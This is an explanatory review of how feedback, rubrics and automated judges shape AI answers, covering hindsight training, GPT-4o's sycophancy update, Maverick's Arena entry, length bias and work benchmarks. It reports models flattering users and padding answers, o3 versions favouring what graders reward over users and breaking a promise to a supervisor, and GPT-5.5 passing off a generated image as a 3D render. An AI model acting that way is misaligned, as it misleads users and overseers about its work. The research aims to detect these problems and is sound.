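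The researchers then tested chatbots based on Llama 3 8B with 200 people, who each shopped for a product with an assigned requirement. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

| How the chatbot was trained | Rating before the outcome | Rating after | Utility | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
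| On immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| On hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before the outcome, the two chatbots received almost identical ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, although one left nearly three times as many people with regrets. An evaluator using only those ratings would have called them equally good. This is the strongest result in the study because it comes from human ratings and an outcome that the researchers could calculate exactly. It is limited because the participants weren't spending their own money and chose from a short menu of questions with prepared answers. A real buyer would probably have looked up the television's specifications.

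The training results depend more heavily on the simulation. Although the researchers call the process RLHF, no human feedback went into training these chatbots. In all ten scenarios they checked, the simulated customer chose the same shop as the majority of 30 people. That is encouraging, but a simulated customer that matched people only 75% of the time would still get ten out of ten about 6% of the time. The simulation shows convincingly that training on early ratings can produce false advice when the customer can't check it, but not how often this happens when developers train on ratings from real people.

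Hindsight would also be harder to apply to open-ended advice than to televisions. The shop has a table of correct answers, so simulating an outcome is easy. For the café, the simulator would have to predict whether closing for a quiet hour saves money or drives regulars away, which even the owner can't do. Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect simulator still helps, because the chatbot's words don't influence the simulator's errors. In their test, a chatbot trained with outcomes simulated by a much smaller model still reached a utility of 0.12. But a chatbot could learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates. If the simulator wrongly predicted that loyalty schemes usually rescue cafés, hindsight would reward the chatbot for recommending them. Field trials of advice could supply real outcomes, but far too slowly to score every answer in training.

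### Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o

In April 2025, two large developers showed how approval can affect models outside experiments. In the first case, Meta customised a version of Llama 4 Maverick for human preference and entered it on Arena. Meta advertised the result in its launch announcement, which Willison quoted. The sentence that praised Maverick's performance for its cost also said that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on Arena. Developers who downloaded Maverick got a different version.

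Meta had partly disclosed the difference. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, it had labelled the entry as optimised for conversation, and Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models. Arena said in a statement, which Willison also reproduced, that Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the entry's replies often contained emoticons in the votes Arena released. Arena ranked the public version below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AI News.

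The two versions of Maverick probably shared most of their knowledge, so they make a better comparison than two unrelated models. The large difference in their results suggests that customising a model's manner can win many votes, though the customised version may also have explained things better. Maverick may not have been an isolated case. Arena's *Sentiment Control* reports that recent models on the company's site seemed more emotionally expressive than their predecessors.

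The other case shows the training more clearly. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The explanation is plausible but tentative, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its account an early assessment.

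The checks before release also failed. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests specifically measured flattery, and OpenAI went ahead because of the positive user results. It later said this was "the wrong call". Similar ratings had helped first to train the model and then to approve it, so the later ratings were unlikely to reveal a fault that the earlier ones had encouraged.

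OpenAI said in its statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is close to the reasoning behind hindsight feedback. A café owner might give a thumbs-up to a reply that calls a loyalty app a brilliant idea, then feel differently after paying for the app.

### Whether flattery and padding have declined

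OpenAI reversed one sudden increase in flattery by withdrawing the update. To address the mistakes it had described, the company also promised to test for flattery before each release, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and block a launch over a model's behaviour even when users liked the model in trials. Neither statement reports how much later models flattered people, so the promises are evidence that OpenAI changed its procedures but not that its models' answers changed.

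Some of the incentives to pad answers have weakened. Style control reduces what a developer can gain on Arena by making answers longer, and the automated judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested in 2026 usually rejected padded answers. Using those judges to score answers in training would discourage padding. But a model that rejects padded answers when judging may still pad its own.

In the 2026 study by Maier and colleagues, ChatGPT-5.5, a recent model, affirmed people's plans much more often than human advisers did and wrote far more. These differences don't prove flattery or padding, because some of the affirmation may have been deserved and a model can produce long text easily. But they make it hard to argue that either problem has disappeared. To measure a trend, researchers could give the same requests to successive versions of a model and compare the replies, as Findeis and colleagues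 did for the two versions of Maverick.

### Learning what the grader wants

In all of these cases, training could have produced habits such as confident claims, long answers or praise even if the model had no representation of who was scoring it. A model might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and provide it. The two are hard to tell apart because, whenever the grader rewards helpful answers, a model that tries to please its grader behaves the same way as one that tries to help its user.

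Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed about their graders. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader preferred a certain style of code and that users preferred the alternative. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

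gap = how often the style appears when the grader supposedly likes it − how often it appears when users supposedly like it

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents had to describe both preferences because a helpful model that was given only the grader's might have treated it as the users' preference too. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither choice made the code better.

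Højmark and colleagues applied this test to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against each of users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. When the documents set two of those three against each other, how much the model favored one over the other changed much less. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on some kinds of task and uncertain on others.

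They also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. When a late version believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, it broke the promise 87% of the time. When it believed the reverse, it did so 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version broke the promise nearly 87% of the time even before reading any documents, so the documents' main effect was to make it do so less often when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

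The result doesn't transfer directly to advice. The documents described an automated code grader, and the versions tested weren't the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, but they suggest that a chat model trained on human feedback might be most aware of what earns rewards in conversation, which is where people ask for advice.

Researchers could test that with the same method. They could teach one copy of a chat model that graders prefer scholarly business advice while café owners prefer plain instructions, teach another copy the reverse, and then ask both the café owner's question. If the first copy recommended a "loyalty ecosystem" and the second told the owner to write down each hour's sales, the model would be fitting its advice to what it was taught graders prefer.

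## How instructions, rating formats and rubrics change the verdict

If models learn what their graders reward, developers can change the models by changing what they ask graders to do. They might reword the instructions, ask graders to choose between two answers instead of scoring each, or write a rubric. Any of these changes can alter which answer wins, but they don't always favour the answer a person could use.

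### What raters are told to value

Instructions often list several good qualities without ranking them. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) told raters to consider an answer's accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, along with their subjective judgement. Both café replies are accurate, coherent and harmless, so a rater who followed this list would have to choose between them on subjective judgement alone.

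In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had lawyers judge legal documents written by a model. The lawyers' instructions dealt mostly with procedure. Under the general notes, they were to spend no more than 20 minutes on each judgement and could skim long source files. When comparing two documents, they had to pick a winner, "even if it feels like a coin toss". The notes contained no rule for weighing length against accuracy.

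The researchers were more explicit with an automated judge, GPT-5.4. Its prompt put legal accuracy, clarity and judgement first and added, "Do not reward verbosity by itself." The judge chose the document that was meant to be better, which was nearly always the longer one, in 136 of 200 pairs (68%). With a simpler prompt that asked only which document better satisfied the task, the same model did so about 60% of the time. The warning therefore didn't make the judge favour short documents. But the prompts also differed in other ways, and only the first allowed ties, so the comparison can't isolate the warning's effect.

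To isolate the effect of an instruction, researchers would give two groups of raters the same pairs of replies and add one sentence to the second group's instructions. For the café, it might be, "Choose the reply that this person could act on with the staff and money they have." If the second group chose the plain reply more often, the added sentence would have caused the difference. If not, raters might already have been reading "helpful" that way, or they might not have known enough about the café to follow the instruction.

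### Scores and comparisons of the same answers

Bansal and colleagues tested whether the rating format changes the verdict. They used answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model that is long out of date. Some people rated single answers from 1 to 7, and others compared two answers and could call a tie. The researchers checked whether the answer with the higher rating had also won the comparison, counting equal ratings as a tie.

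The two formats gave different verdicts on 59.4% of the 500 pairs that people judged and 58% of the 42,000 pairs that GPT-3.5 Turbo judged. Most of the human disagreements involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other. Some of these are unavoidable, because a seven-point scale can't record a slight preference between two answers that both deserve a 5. The formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, or about a third of the pairs in which both formats produced a winner.

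Ordinary disagreement between people may explain much of this. The researchers also found that one person's comparison matched the majority verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. Scoring ratings against comparisons in the same way gives about 63%, so changing the format produced roughly as much disagreement as changing the rater.

The raters' explanations are better evidence that the format affects what people look for. One task asked what the video game series *Age of Empires* is, and supplied a passage about it. One answer summarised the passage, while the other copied it until it reached the length limit. All three people who compared the answers chose the copy, and one praised its "more in depth information". People who rated the answers separately gave the summary a 5 and the copy a 4. One of them gave the copy a 2 because it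 only repeated the input.

Another task asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that used the word "peeling". Neither answer contained a blank. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred a rambling story about two people and an orange, and one called the other answer "kind of boring in comparison". But the separate ratings were 2 for the story and 4 for the other answer, mainly because the story broke so many of the rules.

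In both cases, people who compared answers noticed what one had and the other lacked, while people who rated a single answer checked it against the request. The loyalty scheme in the learned café reply might look like an advantage to a rater comparing it with a reply that has none, but like a burden to a rater checking it against a request from someone with two staff.

These are selected examples, however, and across the whole dataset the winning answers were no longer than the losing ones. The paper's abstract describes the reverse pattern, in which people rate denser answers higher but prefer accuracy when they compare answers. The format can change the verdict, but not always in the same direction.

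The evaluation format also affected which training data looked better. Training on comparisons looked much better than training on ratings when people evaluated answers by comparing them, but there was almost no difference when people rated them. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers. People judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When people made comparisons, the comparison-trained model's picks had a win rate 11.2 percentage points higher than Alpaca's ordinary answers, and the rating-trained model's picks had one 5.3 points higher. When people gave ratings, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively.

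A large difference between models can persist when the rating format changes. In the pilot study by Popp and colleagues, GPT-4 ranked first of four models under all four rating methods. Llama 2 ranked second under three of them but fell behind Luminous Base, a much weaker model on other benchmarks, when raters compared texts in pairs. Each method had only five people, so chance could explain that swap.

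### Lawyers with and without a rubric

Yang and colleagues ran a larger comparison of rubrics and preferences. Their raters were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. The 30 tasks came from a benchmark by Harvey, a legal AI company, and included summarising a credit agreement and drafting questions for a client interview.

For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents at three intended levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. The prompt set the levels of analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance together. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience reviewed this method and found the differences realistic for junior lawyers' work.

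For each task, a lawyer received one document from each level. The lawyer either scored all three against a rubric that legal experts had written, or compared them in pairs. The researchers checked how often the document from the higher level was rated higher.

| | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Correlation with the intended order after pooling | 0.15 | 0.91 |
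| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The rubric scores put pairs in the intended order only slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Comparisons did better and took less than half the time.

The gap looks much larger in the second row because pooling many votes removes noise. If 17 lawyers vote independently on a pair, and each has a 66.9% chance of choosing the document that was meant to be better, their majority will choose it about 93% of the time. Pooling can't improve the rubric results in the same way, because the rubrics' average scores barely followed the intended order.

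The rubrics did poorly partly because they often failed to separate the documents. When the researchers compared two documents on a single criterion, the result was a tie about three quarters of the time. Yet most of the criteria they examined concerned the qualities the prompt had varied, especially completeness. Much of the extra length in the excellent documents therefore seems to have gone to points the rubrics didn't list. Those points may have been insights the rubric writers hadn't anticipated, or padding.

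Deductions also changed the ranking when GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics. It gave the intermediate, good and excellent documents an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points for meeting criteria, then deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material. The totals were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the excellent documents finished last. A document that makes more statements has more chances both to earn and to lose points. For the lawyers' scores, removing the deductions made little difference.

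All eight automated judges in the study followed the intended order more closely when they compared documents than when they used rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 followed it in 89% of its comparisons, well above the lawyers' rate, but in only 46.5% of pairs when it scored by rubric. It may have been better than the lawyers at recognising the qualities in the prompt, or it may have responded more strongly to some feature that went with them.

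### When the weaker document is longer

Length was one such feature. The excellent documents were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones, and always choosing the longer document would have recovered the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons. The lawyers recovered it in 66.9%, so they clearly weren't following that rule, but length could still have influenced them.

The researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again with the lengths reversed. They kept the excellent document and had Claude write a new version of the weaker one that was longer than the excellent one by the original margin. For example, if the excellent document had 1,200 words and the weaker one 600, the new version would have about 1,800. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

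The researchers used a simple model to estimate how much of the original preference went with length:

win rate before = 50 + Q + L

win rate after = 50 + Q − L

L is the number of percentage points associated with being longer, and Q covers every other difference between the documents. L is half the difference between the two win rates, or 13.3, and Q is their average minus 50, or 7.0. Length therefore accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about two thirds. With only 12 lawyers, the share could plausibly be from 44% to 94%.

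Under this model, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent document 57% of the time if both documents had been equally long. That is close to the rubrics' 54.2%, but the two figures cover different sets of pairs, so they don't show that comparisons did better only because lawyers liked long documents. Length may have helped the rubric scores too, since a longer document can meet more criteria. Nobody scored the lengthened documents with a rubric, so the rubrics' result might also have fallen.

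The lawyers who changed their minds weren't necessarily wrong, either, because Claude may have added useful analysis to the weaker document to fill 1,800 words. In the original comparisons, though, the size of the gap in length mattered little. The excellent or good document won 64% of the time when the gap was smallest and 66% when it was largest. If the lawyers had been rewarding the extra analysis, a larger gap should probably have helped more. They may instead have assumed the longer document was more thorough and paid less attention to how much it added.

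The study doesn't vindicate the rubrics, which came from one company and might have done better with different criteria. It also doesn't prove that comparisons identify good legal work, because the intended order was only the order the prompt had asked for. A client who needs an answer before a meeting might do better with the intermediate memo at half the length. The seven lawyers with at least 20 years' experience followed the intended order least often, in 55.7% of comparisons. They may have valued brevity more or read less carefully, but the group is too small to tell which.

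### Rubrics for exam questions

The strongest recent case for rubrics comes from exams, where the right answer is usually known. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six versions of two inexpensive models answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same six versions then graded every answer against rubrics based on the official marking guidance.

The graders agreed closely. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between graders only 0.2%. Letting a grader reason for longer hardly changed its marks, and more expensive models gave almost the same marks as inexpensive ones.

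Length did not obviously raise scores. Claude Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's, but they averaged 0.875 of full marks against Luna's 0.868. This comparison isn't conclusive, because Sonnet's answers could have been slightly worse in other ways and made up the difference through length. Within a single question, longer answers did tend to score higher, which Lin attributes to their covering more of what the question required.

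Lin then removed parts of the rubric to see which mattered. The table shows the reliability of the marks for 12 of the questions, where 1 means the marks don't depend on who grades.

| What the grader could see | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Criteria, score levels and any official answer | 0.880 |
| The official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Without the official answer, the graders became less consistent and their marks rose by an average of 7.4% of full marks. The criteria and score levels made no measurable difference. Ye and colleagues found much the same with GPT-4 in 2023.

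This is good evidence that answer keys help graders, but weaker evidence that rubrics help them judge advice. Without a key, graders could still tell the answers apart when they could work out the solution themselves, as with a mathematics question. But nobody can work out from a café owner's short message whether rent or wages are causing the losses. The exam essays are closer to such advice, and graders gave the six models' essays nearly identical marks whatever guidance they had. The essays may have been equally good, or the graders may have missed the differences. Lin had no human markers who could settle which it was.

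### When a rubric rewards style

A rubric can also favour an impressive-sounding answer directly, if its author includes criteria for style. The simplest scoring rule counts the criteria that an answer meets:

score = criteria met / all criteria

*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a flawed rubric for a question whose answer is Canberra. The rubric has one criterion for correctness and two for style. A wrong answer in the right style meets two of the three criteria and scores 67%, while a correct answer in the wrong style meets one and scores 33%. The wrong answer wins even if the judge applies every criterion perfectly. The example doesn't show how common such rubrics are.

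The researchers propose testing each criterion before adopting it. One model writes the best answer it can that breaks the criterion, then edits that answer to meet it. If another model doesn't choose the edited version over the original, the criterion is probably unnecessary. In one of their examples, a rubric for a question about prime numbers requires at least two reasoning steps. An answer that reaches the right choice in one valid step is just as good, so the criterion fails the test.

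Reading the rubric isn't a reliable substitute for this test. The researchers added a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from existing benchmarks, including HealthBench, which tests medical chatbots. They asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash to pick the better rubric. On HealthBench, it was right 40% of the time from the text of the rubrics and 91% of the time after seeing answers that satisfied each one. The test also has a weakness, because a model biased toward headings would favor a criterion that rewards them.

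Automated judges can also be lenient when they apply a rubric to their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that this leniency could shift a model's HealthBench score by up to 10 points. The bias affected criteria about communication more than criteria about accuracy, and deductions more than rewards. But it was much weaker with rubrics than with pairwise comparisons, and a majority vote among several models reduced it further.

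Human raters can have a related problem, since their overall impression of an answer can affect their marks on separate criteria. Similarly, confident wording led raters in the study by Hosking and colleagues to miss factual errors. A rater who thinks the learned café reply sounds expert may assume it is also feasible. A rubric helps most against this when raters can check each criterion by pointing to a sentence in the answer.

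### A café rubric and its repair

Consider an invented rubric that gives a café reply one point for each business consideration it mentions.

| Criterion | Learned reply | Plain reply |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses margins or costs | 1 | 1 |
| Discusses the product mix | 1 | 0 |
| Discusses staffing | 1 | 1 |
| Discusses customer loyalty | 1 | 0 |
| Names a recognised technique | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **5** | **2** |

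A careful rater who applies every criterion correctly will give the learned reply full marks, even though it doesn't tell the owner where to start. Each criterion sounds reasonable, but the one on loyalty only requires the reply to mention it. "Build a loyalty ecosystem" therefore gets the same point as a detailed explanation of how to win back one regular customer.

A corrected rubric could award points for a feasible next step and deduct points for an unusable one. If a recommendation had two faults, the rater would apply only the larger deduction.

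| Criterion | Points | Learned reply | Plain reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a first step that two staff could take this week | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Explains what to do depending on the result | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| Explains how to tell whether the change worked | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each recommendation without a clear first action | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| Each recommendation beyond the café's staff or money | −2 | −2 | 0 |
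| **Total** | | **−5** | **5** |

The plain reply earns 3 points for telling the owner to record each hour's sales, and 2 for explaining when to close for an hour or raise a price. It misses the last point because it doesn't suggest checking later whether profits rose. The learned reply loses a point each for its advice on margins, the sales mix and staffing, and 2 for the loyalty ecosystem. These deductions apply at any level of quality, unlike the cap in DeepResearchGym's insight prompt.

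A model could still exploit the new rubric. If the learned reply opened with "This week, list your ten best-selling items", it would gain 3 points without becoming much more useful. To address this, the rubric could require the first step to produce something that a later step uses, as the plain reply does with its sales record.

The deductions could also discourage good advice. A long reply with nine sound suggestions and one that needs extra staff would lose 2 points, while a very short reply would risk nothing. A sensible adviser who only asked how much rent the café pays would score zero. The author could avoid this by giving the 3 points for either a feasible step or a question whose answer would change the advice.

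However a rubric is worded, raters can't deduct points for faults that depend on facts they can't see, such as the terms of the staff's contracts. Even a rater who knew those facts might give 3 points for a price cut, the kind of easy step that hurt weaker businesses in the Kenyan trial. A rubric can give points for including a way to detect such a loss early, but it can't guarantee that the advice will work.

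### Judging finished work

Some benchmarks ask models for finished work instead of advice, so that experts can inspect the result. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) covers 44 occupations and bases its tasks on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. According to the research group Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees the task and two pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human professional, and ranks the two pieces without knowing which is which.

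Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that experts judged Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time, the highest rate in the first results. The leading model in later results from OpenAI reached about 74% on the same measure.

Appearance seems to have contributed to the early scores. OpenAI found that Claude was especially strong on visual quality, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy, calculations and following instructions but lost more often because of formatting. Claude still finished slightly ahead. An update to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude won 45 to 48% of comparisons when the work was a PDF, spreadsheet or slide presentation, but only 14% when it was plain text, compared with 22% for GPT-5 on plain text.

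Experts may have preferred Claude's layouts on tasks where they could see them. But the plain-text tasks were different tasks and may have been harder for Claude. Good formatting can also be part of the job, since a manager can't present slides whose text runs off the page. To measure the effect of appearance, researchers would have to ask experts to judge the same content in both a polished and a basic layout.

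The Remote Labor Index tests AI models on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the model's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a client would accept it as at least equally good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the highest success rate rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's launch to 15.8%, achieved by Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the launch to October 2025 and the newer result to July 2026, but reports that result as 16.1%.

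One project asked for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive image, but made it with an image generator instead of its 3D model of the room. The 3D model was misshapen and had no surface detail. A client who looked only at the image might have been pleased, then found that nobody could use the model to change the design. A human evaluator could detect the fake by opening the 3D file.

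An automated judge was much easier to satisfy. The Center for AI Safety built one that opened the files in real applications, and set its threshold so that its acceptance rate for four older models matched that of human evaluators. It then accepted far too much work from two newer models:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

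The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, so it could help developers track progress. But it couldn't use professional software well enough to inspect the work properly. Newer models may produce work that looks better but still has hidden faults, so a judge whose threshold suited cruder work could accept too much of it.

GDPval's 74% and the Remote Labor Index's 15.8% come from very different projects, so the gap between them doesn't show that one set of graders is stricter. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, also point out that the tasks in both are well defined and relatively self-contained. A real client may change the brief halfway through or leave out something important. Graders who inspect finished work can find a broken formula or a fake image, but they do so before the client has used the work, whereas hindsight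 feedback is given after there is a result.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, brought the judging closer to actual use by giving models tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, including graphic design and planning research projects, and holding them to the standards they expect of people. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% on the rubrics. The usefulness of their work depends on which points they missed, since a colleague could fix a few untidy labels in minutes but might have to discard a research plan that measured the wrong thing.
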